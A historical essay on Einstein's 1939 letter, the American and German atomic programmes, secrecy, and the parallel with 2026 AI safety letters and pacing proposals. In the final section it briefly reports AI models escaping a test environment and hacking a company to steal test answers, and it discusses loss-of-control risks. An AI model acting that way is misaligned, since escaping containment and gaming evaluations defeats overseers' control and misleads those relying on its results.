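In November 1939 Briggs's committee told Roosevelt that uranium might yield both power and a bomb, and recommended obtaining 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. By November 1940 researchers had spent only about $3,200 of the $6,000 grant on graphite and cadmium, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account by the physicist Henry Smyth.

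When the committee met in late April 1940, experiments had confirmed Bohr's argument about uranium-235, but the members recommended nothing definite because Columbia's measurements on carbon were due soon. In June, after those results favoured graphite, a group of physicists advising Briggs asked for about $140,000. Most of it would have gone to a trial pile with a fifth to a quarter of the material they thought a chain reaction would need. On 8 November the NDRC signed a contract with Columbia for the $40,000 that Bush had promised.

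The NDRC's takeover of the committee had mixed effects. *The Manhattan Project*, F. G. Gosling's history for the Energy Department, credits the takeover with giving uranium research more influence and better access to money, although Smyth notes that the Army and Navy still supplied the first funds. Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the committee for security reasons, which excluded Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, who had pressed hardest for the work, but Fermi and Szilard joined its subcommittees in the summer of 1941.

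By November 1941 the NDRC had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total. MIT's radar laboratory alone had a budget of several million dollars.

Gross and Sampat report that the NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military relevance. Their doubts were reasonable. In 1940 a single mass spectrometer, the instrument that had separated the first traces of uranium-235, would have taken 27,000 years to produce one gram. Physicists were also scarce and needed for other war work.

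### The physicists' review

Ernest Lawrence was the most impatient critic. His laboratory at Berkeley had found that uranium-238 turns into a new element, plutonium, after it absorbs a neutron. By May 1941 his colleague Glenn Seaborg had shown that plutonium was 1.7 times as likely to split as uranium-235. This gave the Columbia pile a clearer military purpose. The pile might make plutonium from ordinary uranium, and chemists could then separate the two because they are different elements. Karl Compton passed Lawrence's views on to Bush and warned that Briggs was moving too slowly.

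Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs and asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Smyth writes that Briggs himself wanted a review, while Gross and Sampat attribute it to the disagreement within the NDRC. Gross and Sampat describe the reviewers as physicists who were not deeply involved in fission research, but Lawrence was one of them.

The chairman was Karl's brother Arthur. In May 1941 Arthur Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, recommended six months of intensified effort. He thought the results would probably justify a large programme but might show that vigorous effort was no longer worthwhile. He gave dates for three military uses:

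- radioactive material to scatter over enemy territory, not before 1943;
- engines for submarines and other ships, at least three years after the first chain reaction;
- bombs, hardly before 1945.

Compton doubted that anyone could produce a usable chain reaction for much less than $2 million. He also reassured Jewett that uranium research would not take many people away from more urgent work, since most of the physicists and chemists at Columbia and Chicago were not qualified for important posts in other defence projects.

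Bush needed to know whether uranium could matter in the present war, and Compton could not promise this. Compton's committee considered only bombs that used slow neutrons. A slow reaction might blow the uranium apart before much of it had split, so the committee still could not explain how a bomb would work. In July a second review panel, with engineers added, supported the work on scientific grounds but could not promise immediate applications. The NDRC approved another $267,000.

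### What the British added

A few days after the second review, Bush and Conant received a draft report from London. The British government had set up the MAUD Committee (1941) the previous spring to study whether a uranium weapon was possible. It drew on work by Frisch and Peierls and was far more definite than the American reviews:

- Sufficiently pure uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, which answered a question that Szilard had left open in August 1939.
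- About 10 kilograms would be enough for an enormous explosion, and existing aircraft could carry the bomb.
- A bomb could be ready in about two years if the uranium-235 came from a very large gaseous diffusion plant, which would filter uranium gas through porous barriers.

The estimate of 10 kilograms mattered because it let people judge how large a factory they would need. Uranium-235 makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium, so 1.4 tonnes of natural uranium contains enough for a bomb. By the end of 1941, American researchers thought that a diffusion plant producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would need about 5,000 stages and cost tens of millions of dollars. Such a plant would produce enough for a bomb every ten days. If each bomb had needed several tonnes of uranium-235, the same plant would have taken years to produce enough for one.

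Bush then had Compton's committee, enlarged again, study critical mass and destructive power. Its report of 6 November, which Smyth quotes, finally concentrated on a bomb.

| | Compton's committee, May 1941 | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Compton's committee, November 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 needed | No figure | About 10 kg | 2 to 100 kg |
| When bombs might be ready | Hardly before 1945 | In about two years | In three or four years, with all possible effort |
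| Reaction considered | Slow neutrons | Fast neutrons | Fast neutrons |

The first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, so the Americans were right about the date and the British were about two years too early. The comparison is a little unfair to the British, because nobody started at once on the scale the MAUD Committee wanted. The British also dismissed plutonium and electromagnetic separation, both of which later worked. Their report was persuasive because it described to Bush a specific weapon that might be ready in time, including its mass and how to produce it.

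It also reached him despite Briggs. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, came to the United States that summer and pressed the British case. The online encyclopedia article *S 1 Executive Committee* says that Briggs had locked the British papers in a safe. That may have kept his own committee uninformed, but it cannot have delayed Bush and Conant much, because they had seen the draft in July.

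Conant changed his mind in September. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as saying he had wanted the project "put in wraps for the duration of the war". Once he saw plans for a definite weapon, he thought "we must do it first".

### October to December 1941

Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October without waiting for Compton's third report. Bush summarised the British findings, discussed cost and time, and stressed that the predictions were uncertain and rested only on laboratory data.

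Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without further permission. He let Bush explore construction with the Army, said he could find the money, and restricted discussion of policy to himself, Wallace, Bush, Conant, the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff. Two days later Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work.

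This fell short of an order to build a bomb. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, which takes its quotations from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, describes the decision as taking several months. Bush sent Roosevelt the third Academy report on 27 November. Roosevelt returned it on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten note that began "V. B. OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe.

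The expansion had begun before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. Members of the uranium section heard about its reorganisation just before the attack, and the Carnegie Endowment dates the full-scale effort to 6 December 1941, the day before. The attack mostly increased the money available and people's willingness to spend it quickly. On 18 December the uranium section gave Lawrence $400,000 for electromagnetic separation, more than the NDRC had approved for all sixteen uranium projects by November.

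Lawrence had recently reported that he could collect one microgram of partly purified uranium-235 an hour. At that rate, 10 kilograms would have taken more than a million years. Nobody had achieved a chain reaction either. That required *k* to exceed 1, and in Fermi's latest trial pile it was only about 0.87. Smyth concedes that the tangible progress since 1940 "was not great" and thinks the change in attitudes may have mattered more.

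### Five ways to make bomb material

Bush moved the uranium work out of the NDRC and ran it directly from OSRD, with three scientists in charge of the main programmes. Harold Urey at Columbia led the work on diffusion, centrifuges and heavy water, Lawrence led electromagnetic separation, and Arthur Compton at Chicago led the work on the chain reaction and the theory of the weapon.

In May 1942 five methods were still in contention. Gosling counts four because he treats the two kinds of pile as one.

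| Method | How it works | Main problem in 1942 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas passes through thousands of porous barriers, and the lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly more easily | Finding a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch that would not corrode | Full-scale plant |
| Centrifuge | A spinning cylinder pushes the heavier uranium-238 outwards | Vibration kept breaking the parts, and a plant would need tens of thousands of machines | Cancelled in November 1942 |
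| Electromagnetic | A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more | Very small output | Full-scale plant |
| Graphite pile | A chain reaction in ordinary uranium turns some of it into plutonium | No chain reaction until December | Full-scale plant |
| Heavy-water pile | The same, with heavy water slowing the neutrons instead of graphite | Very little heavy water | Abandoned in 1943 |

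On 23 May the programme leaders recommended taking every method to the pilot-plant stage while planning full production, because they could not identify a clear favourite. Military officials also argued that Germany was probably working on a bomb and that even a short delay could be catastrophic.

Expert opinion changed so much over the next six months that choosing one method early would have been very risky. In the autumn the scientists in charge considered committing entirely to Lawrence's electromagnetic method until Conant dissuaded them. On 14 November they ranked the diffusion plant below both the electromagnetic plant and the first pile. Two weeks later a review committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at MIT, ranked diffusion first and doubted that Lawrence could ever make a useful quantity.

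OSRD backed nearly every method of separating uranium isotopes, but not Philip Abelson's, which placed liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot pipe and a cold one. The Uranium Committee decided in 1940 that this was not worth pursuing, but the Navy kept funding it. By January 1942 a single column was performing at least as well as the early diffusion and centrifuge equipment.

### Building before the proof

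Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took command in September 1942, wanted to move even faster. On 12 November the project's military policy committee agreed to skip pilot plants for diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the pile, and go straight to full-scale construction. Groves asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium plant. Its managers replied that mass production might be possible by 1945 at best, but thought the chances were low. DuPont took the job for a one-dollar fee and no patent rights, and the government agreed to protect it against losses.

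On 1 December, Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day, in a racket court at the University of Chicago. Their pile contained 400 tons of graphite, 6 tons of uranium metal and 50 tons of uranium oxide. It first ran at half a watt, and ten days later at 200 watts.

At 200 watts, the pile would have had to run for at least 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. According to Smyth, making a kilogram of plutonium a day means releasing between 500,000 and 1,500,000 kilowatts, and the pile produced 0.2 kilowatts. Even at the lower figure, a kilogram would take 2.5 million days, or about 6,800 years, and 10 kilograms would take about 68,000 years. Smyth thought a bomb might need anything from 1 to 100 kilograms, which gives a full range of about 7,000 to 2 million years, so the 70,000-year figure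 is only a rough illustration.

The pile proved that a chain reaction was possible, which was its purpose, but it was not designed to produce plutonium in quantity. A plant making a kilogram of plutonium a day would need at least 2.5 million times its power. Smyth comments that in peacetime nobody "in his right mind" would attempt such an increase in a single step. DuPont built a small pile in Tennessee, but it had to design the production piles at Hanford, Washington, before it could learn much from the small one.

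On 28 December Roosevelt approved the construction programme, which Bush had costed at $500 million.

### When the Army took over

Sources date the handover differently because the Army took over construction long before it took over research:

- **March 1942:** Army representatives began attending the uranium section's meetings.
- **June 1942:** the Army took charge of construction.
- **13 August 1942:** a general order formally established the Manhattan Engineer District.
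- **17 September 1942:** the Army put Groves in command.
- **1 May 1943:** OSRD's research contracts passed to the Army, according to Gross and Sampat. The National Archives gives 31 March, which may be the date of the decision to transfer them.

Bush, Conant and Tolman stayed on as advisers.

OSRD had written more than 100 fission contracts, totalling $19 million. Groves had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, so OSRD's contracts came to less than 1 percent of the cost. Most of the rest went on factories and towns for their workers. But the $19 million paid for research that narrowed five production methods to three. It was also a large sum for OSRD, which had spent $28 million on radar by April 1943. A proposal for a modern "Manhattan Project" could mean funding research into whether something is possible, as OSRD did, or running an enormous construction programme once the government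 has decided to build it, as the Army mainly did.

### Did the letter cause the bomb?

The case for the letter's importance rests on the continuity of the work that followed. Roosevelt set up Briggs's committee in response to the letter, the NDRC absorbed the committee, and the Army eventually inherited the work. The Nuclear Museum points out that the government had no efficient link with scientists in 1939 and that the committee was meant to provide one. Its page on the letter says there is "no doubt" that the letter was vital, and Not Even Past calls it a tipping point in history. Gosling writes that "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project", but he thinks the later decisions followed logically from Roosevelt's first tentative ones in 1939.

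The best evidence for this view is a footnote in which Gross and Sampat say that the NDRC took on uranium at Roosevelt's explicit request. Bush's colleagues were divided over uranium research, and Conant wanted to shelve it, so they might well have left it out if the president had not already had a uranium committee to transfer to them. The committee's money also supported the graphite experiments at Columbia, which led to the piles that produced plutonium for the bombs tested in New Mexico and dropped on Nagasaki.

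In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) argues that the letter may have made little difference. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, he says, and something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. Wellerstein attributes the later change in outlook to the British and to Bush, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who took the work out of the committee's hands. Without that change, he thinks, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

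The British report did not depend on Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, and Bush would presumably have received the report without it. Private foundations paid for most American fission research in 1939 and 1940, so some of it would have continued without the Uranium Committee.

The committee may even have delayed the work, because its existence let officials assume that somebody was dealing with uranium. Richard Rhodes, in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), criticises how slowly support came, though the American Institute of Physics finds his view sometimes "jaundiced" because he writes with hindsight. The unspent money, the decision in April 1940 to wait for one more measurement, and the shortage of materials support Rhodes. At the end of 1941, two years after the committee had recommended buying uranium oxide in bulk, the country had only a few grains of good uranium metal and a few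 pounds of very impure powder.

Yet in May 1941 Arthur Compton congratulated the committee on its "excellent progress", and Lawrence, its harshest critic, approved the report. Compton may have been polite because he wanted the NDRC to give Briggs more money. Still, the main obstacle was that Americans had not yet worked out that a fairly small bomb was possible. A more energetic chairman could have bought materials sooner, but would have struggled to justify a full-scale programme without that calculation.

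The order of events is fairly clear from the records. Einstein's letter led to the creation of the Uranium Committee, and two years later the British findings persuaded Bush to ask for a much larger effort. He presented those findings to Roosevelt in October 1941. This is good evidence that the MAUD Committee and Bush, rather than Einstein, turned a small research programme into an attempt to build a bomb.

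Nobody can show from these records what would have happened without the letter, as Wellerstein acknowledges about his own thought experiment. The letter's popular reputation is also weak evidence of its influence, because the government encouraged that reputation. Wellerstein reports that officials inserted copies of the letter into many early copies of Smyth's book. He sees this as a way of justifying the bomb, since few people would argue with a famous pacifist who had thought it necessary.

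The letter's effect on timing is the hardest to judge. The first test came three weeks before Hiroshima, and Japan announced its surrender within days of the Nagasaki bomb. If the NDRC had started on uranium even six months later because Roosevelt had no Uranium Committee to transfer to it, the war might have ended before the bomb was ready. So even if the letter sped up research only slightly, it could have affected whether the United States used the bomb.

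## The fear of a German bomb and today's warnings about AI

On 24 April 1939, three months before Einstein signed his letter, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Ministry in Berlin that nuclear physics would probably lead to an explosive far more powerful than any in use. The first country to have it, they said, would gain an advantage no other could match. Einstein had only hearsay about Germany when he wrote to Roosevelt, but he was right to suspect that Germans had also seen that a bomb might be possible.

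### What Germany did

The German army gathered its physicists soon after the war began and took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, as Einstein reported to Sachs in March 1940. In the first winter of the war, Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theoretical physicist, told the army that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an enormously powerful explosive. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the senior official's son whom Einstein had mentioned in 1939, suggested that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new element that would also work in a bomb. Germany's conquests that year gave it large stocks of Belgian uranium and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water.

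By early 1942 German and American experts were giving their governments similar advice. A German army report estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive material, while Compton's committee had estimated 2 to 100. Both groups thought a bomb was several years away, but only the Americans went ahead with building one.

Germany decided against a bomb gradually, although popular accounts often say that Hitler made the decision in June 1942. The army concluded over the winter of 1941–42 that uranium was unlikely to affect the war and handed most of the research to a civilian council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Heisenberg and other physicists. Speer wrote in his memoirs that they asked for surprisingly little money, and that he dropped the idea of a bomb that autumn after they told him to expect nothing for three or four years.

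People usually give three reasons for the decision:

- A bomb would come too late to affect the war.
- Germany was short of materials and labour, and needed both for other weapons.
- Heisenberg could not promise that a nuclear explosion would not run out of control and set fire to the atmosphere.

The evidence for the first two is good. The story about the atmosphere comes from Speer's recollections, published more than twenty years later, and he does not present it as the deciding factor.

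Another popular story is that Heisenberg and his colleagues held the bomb back on purpose. The journalist Robert Jungk spread it in the 1950s, and Thomas Powers revived it in the 1990s. Historians who have studied the German technical reports, notably Mark Walker, find little support for it. In August 1945, ten captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence was secretly recording them. Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because they had not wanted to succeed, and Otto Hahn replied that he did not believe it.

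Research continued on a small scale. Germany spent about 8 million marks on it during the war, roughly a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project cost. In the spring of 1945, Heisenberg's group was still trying to get a chain reaction in a cave at Haigerloch, more than two years after Fermi had achieved one in Chicago.

### What the Allies knew

The Americans could not know any of this in 1942. On 23 May, less than two weeks before Speer met Heisenberg, their programme leaders recommended pursuing every method of making bomb material, partly because Germany might be ahead.

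By early 1944 British intelligence had largely concluded that Germany had no large programme to build an atomic bomb. Groves wanted firmer proof and relied on the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe. In Strasbourg late that year, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found some of Weizsäcker's papers, which convinced him that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer that the United States would not have to use its own bomb now. The officer answered that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

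Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He left at the end of 1944 because the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but agreed to tell his colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Although many other scientists had joined for fear of a German bomb, he is the only one generally known to have quit because the Germans had given up.

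The fear of a German bomb was well founded from 1939 to 1941. It was out of date from 1942, but Allied scientists had no good way of knowing that until 1944.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In February 1939, before any government had asked for secrecy, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris to propose that physicists hold back results on neutrons from fission. He and Fermi sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay them. Colleagues approached the British, who were willing to cooperate. Joliot-Curie answered that the idea was reasonable but had come too late. Two days after Joliot-Curie's team published its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, Harteck and Groth wrote to the German War Ministry. They might have written anyway, but this was the kind of reaction Szilard had feared.

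Szilard recalled in his *Reminiscences* that Fermi at first called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi objected that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard thought caution meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions, while Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility.

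Szilard had more success in 1940, after Fermi's measurement showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons. Szilard wanted the result kept secret. Fermi was angry, but Columbia's dean, George Pegram, sided with Szilard. Early the next year Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured impure graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, and the Germans relied on heavy water instead. Bothe could have discovered his mistake from Fermi's result, so people often credit Szilard with delaying the German reactor. Walker's history makes this less certain, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found that impurities were the problem, and the army judged that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much.

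Three studies written with AI in mind assess this record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises them in a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI.

Katja Grace concluded in a 2015 case study that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. She thinks they probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Her assessment seems fair, since the journals' 1940 system worked after his private letters had failed.

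The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) is more sceptical. Soviet spies got the main ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its guards and censors. Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas behind very powerful AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. That would leave the leading developer very little time for safety work, which some people propose postponing until just before someone builds such AI, on the assumption that the leader will have time to spare.

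Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations and undermine the trust that countries need to cooperate. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos is a small example of the harm to deliberation. The scientists there could hardly debate whether their original purpose still held when the one man who had left over that question could not tell them why.

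### The petition and Einstein's regret

By the spring of 1945 Szilard was trying to restrain the programme he had helped to start. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that March to get Szilard a meeting, but Roosevelt died before it took place. Szilard then saw James Byrnes, soon to be President Truman's secretary of state, but failed to persuade him.

On 17 July, the day after the test in New Mexico, 70 scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition that Szilard had drafted. They said they had worked on the bomb because Germany might attack with one, and that this danger was over. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility himself. They also warned that if rival powers acquired such weapons without any control, cities everywhere would be in "continuous danger of sudden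 annihilation".

The petition went through Army channels, and Groves held it until 1 August, when it reached the office of the Secretary of War. Truman apparently never saw it, for which accounts sometimes wrongly blame Byrnes. In 1939 Szilard had bypassed officials by going through Sachs, but he could not do so in 1945, when the Army controlled both the project and his mail about it.

Einstein did regret signing the letter, but people usually quote only half of what he said. Linus Pauling's notes from a visit in November 1954 record him calling it the "one great mistake" of his life. In the same sentence, Einstein said there was some justification, because the Germans might have made the bomb. He had told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail. In 1952 he wrote to the Japanese magazine *Kaizō* that the chance of German success had left him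 no other choice. The *Kaizō* letter is the best evidence of the three, because Einstein wrote it himself.

The evidence that Einstein said he wished he had become a watchmaker is much weaker. That popular line seems to have first appeared in print in 1965, ten years after his death. He did write in 1954 that he would rather be a plumber or a peddler than a scientist, but he was complaining about American scholars' lack of independence.

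### Was it a race at all?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, has built the best-known argument that AI researchers should take the 1939 letter as a warning against writing another one. He pairs the bomb with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts believed that the Soviet Union was about to have far more long-range missiles than the United States. His argument has five steps:

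1. Intelligent, well-meaning experts believed that they were in a race with an expansionist dictatorship.
2. They therefore urged the government to sprint, and joined in themselves. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP.
3. They were wrong. Germany gave up in 1942. American intelligence had predicted several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959, but in 1961 it found four, when the United States had about forty.
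4. The sprint would not have happened without the experts. Its main effect was to bring dangerous weapons forward, perhaps by ten years for the bomb and five for the missiles.
5. People worried about AI could make the same mistake. If they came to believe that China might reach AGI first, they might push for an American sprint and bring forward a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

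Belfield concludes from this that experts should make sure a rival really is sprinting, distrust demands for secrecy, and use their power to refuse. Part of his evidence comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the Air Force. Ellsberg wrote that his security clearances had been his undoing, because the secret estimates he saw kept him and his colleagues working on a threat that did not exist.

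The missile case supports the third step better than the bomb case does. The Soviet Union never built the large early force that the Americans feared. Germany had a bomb programme with official backing, excellent scientists and a head start, though it stopped pursuing a bomb partway through. An American looking for proof of a German effort in 1940 could have found some.

The fourth step is the weakest. The British reached their conclusions about the bomb independently, and those conclusions did more than Einstein's letter to start the American effort. The ten-year delay is a guess, and physicists in several countries had already read the papers on fission. Even a one-year delay, though, would have prevented the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and the arms race might have begun differently.

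The best reply to Belfield's argument, which he accepts, is that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew at the time. Suppose *p* is the chance that Germany would have got the bomb first without an American programme, *G* is the harm Hitler would have done with it, and *A* is the harm of developing nuclear weapons sooner. If an American bomb would have prevented *G*, the programme was worth starting whenever *p* × *G* was greater than *A*. With *p* at 10 percent, *G* had to be more than ten times *A*, and a refugee from Hitler could easily have believed that it was in 1939.

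By December 1944, *p* was close to zero, and no defensible value of *G* could outweigh *A* in the same sum. The reply therefore justifies starting the programme much better than continuing it after Strasbourg. By then the factories were nearly finished, thousands of people had spent years on them, and the country was still at war with Japan. Belfield's advice to check for a rival before starting seems right but incomplete, because a government would also need to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop.

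Officials have also underestimated rivals. Many in the United States expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build a bomb, but it took four years. Belfield mentions this case but argues mainly from imagined gaps, which makes alarm look worse than complacency.

An American atomic bomb posed little danger to Americans until another country had one. But if an advanced AI system could escape its builder's control, winning the race would not remove the danger, and *A* might be as large as *G*. Belfield's conclusion is therefore stronger for AI than for the bomb, but only for someone who already thinks loss of control is fairly likely. Someone who doubts that and fears Chinese AI will reach the opposite conclusion using the same formula.

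Belfield's picture of a future sprint also needs updating. He scaled the Manhattan Project's peak spending to about $84 billion a year and imagined a government spending it. Technology companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Not all of that goes to the most advanced models, but it is probably too late to prevent a sprint by advising experts not to ask for one.

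### The failure of international control

Many of the scientists who built the bomb hoped that countries would agree to control it together. Niels Bohr had appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt during the war. In 1946 the American government's Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international body that would control uranium and other raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The financier Bernard Baruch, whom Sachs had suggested as a messenger for Einstein's letter, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe regard this period as a rare moment when powerful states seriously discussed avoiding an arms race.

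Zaidi and Dafoe blame the Baruch Plan's failure on growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, concern for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study also covered in Hatz's review, put more weight on fairness. The United States would have kept its bombs until the international control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop trying to build any, so Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because both powers were by then vulnerable to each other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

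Both explanations could be true, and both suggest the same difficulty for AI. The leading country is best placed to propose a halt, but its proposal is also the one rivals have most reason to distrust. Zaidi and Dafoe still see some value in the attempt, because a crisis briefly made people take seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

### The AI letters of 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The signatories feared that AI systems would soon take over much of AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed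 to control the pace of that work.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces an early tally in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. About half the names came from Anthropic, so the statement is better evidence of worry among senior researchers than of agreement across the industry.

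The AI workers' statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone if companies keep going, found the wording too soft and would have asked for an option to stop. Szilard needed only one famous signature in 1939 and could describe the danger in stronger terms than he used with Briggs. A statement that needs more than a thousand signatures has to leave out anything that some of the signatories would not accept.

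The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects three objections: China would have no reason to wait, companies worried about their own products could simply stop, and large companies may want rules that keep smaller competitors out. The signatories answer the first two by saying that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. That description is fair if falling behind is as harmful as the companies believe, but it does not excuse a company from safety measures it could manage by itself.

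Pressure grew in September, when state legislators behind three AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing their work, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Officials were appealing to scientists and executives, the reverse of 1939. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then asked the industry to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

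On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. The accord mentions possible future laws, but auditing each company separately does little to solve the problem the July signatories described, which was that nobody could slow down alone.

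The October letter asked for more. Its roughly 400 signatories, scientists from 34 countries, included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they wanted an international body to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Until governments set one up, developers were to keep such models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The letter calls this "airgapping (disconnecting from the internet)", as quoted in Landymore's *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. A few days before the letter appeared,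 the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

| | Who signed | To whom | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | Einstein | President Roosevelt | A go-between, attention to uranium ore, help in finding money for research | A committee and $6,000 |
| July 1945 | 70 scientists in Chicago | President Truman | No use against Japan without public terms and a refusal | Truman apparently never saw it |
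| July 2026 | Over 1,100 AI company employees at first | The US government | Help in developing tools to pace AI research | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it; Trump later rejected a slowdown |
| October 2026 | About 400 scientists | Governments and AI developers | An international body, containment standards, a register of incidents | LeCun disagreed; Virkkunen had already called EU law sufficient |

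The AI letters resemble Szilard's petition more than Einstein's letter. Einstein asked a government to help research along, whereas the October signatories want governments to contain a technology that companies have already built. The July statement falls between the two. It is about restraint, but its request is for help in developing something, and a government could respond by funding research, much as Roosevelt's committee did.

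In 1939, fear of Germany was a reason to do what the physicists wanted, and it got Szilard his committee, but a similar fear of a rival now gives a president a reason to refuse a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants few rules so that the United States stays ahead. This may be why the July signatories asked for an international effort, since an agreement that also bound China would remove much of the objection.

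### Two commentaries on the parallel

*Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, which Michael Posner wrote for general readers, compares today's AI researchers with the Manhattan Project's scientists, who saw the danger of their work but felt powerless to limit it. Posner directs a centre on business and human rights at New York University. His comparison with 1945 is good, but his account of 1939 is less reliable. He writes that Einstein and Szilard encouraged a nuclear weapons programme and that their letter precipitated the Manhattan Project. They asked for much less, and the project owed more to the British report. AI researchers also have more power than he suggests, at least collectively, and some of those raising the alarm run the companies.

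The sociologist Yashwant Singh makes a more detailed case. Singh, in *AI Has Its Einstein Moment. It’s Missing Everything That Came After*, argues that the 1939 warning worked because of four conditions that AI lacks:

- a single technology with a specific danger;
- a government able to act;
- an enemy that made the danger urgent;
- a fairly contained community of scientists.

He wants binding rules with independent checks, agreements between rivals that do not depend on trust, and a say for the people AI affects. Like Posner, he is writing for the public, so there is no official to reply.

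Singh is right that warnings do little without institutions to act on them, but 1939 was less favourable than he thinks. Fission research was already public, with almost a hundred papers published by that October. The government could act but took two years to do much. The institution that eventually mattered was the NDRC, which Bush had designed for other purposes. The AI debate also has an enemy, since American politicians talk about China constantly, and this has sped the technology up.

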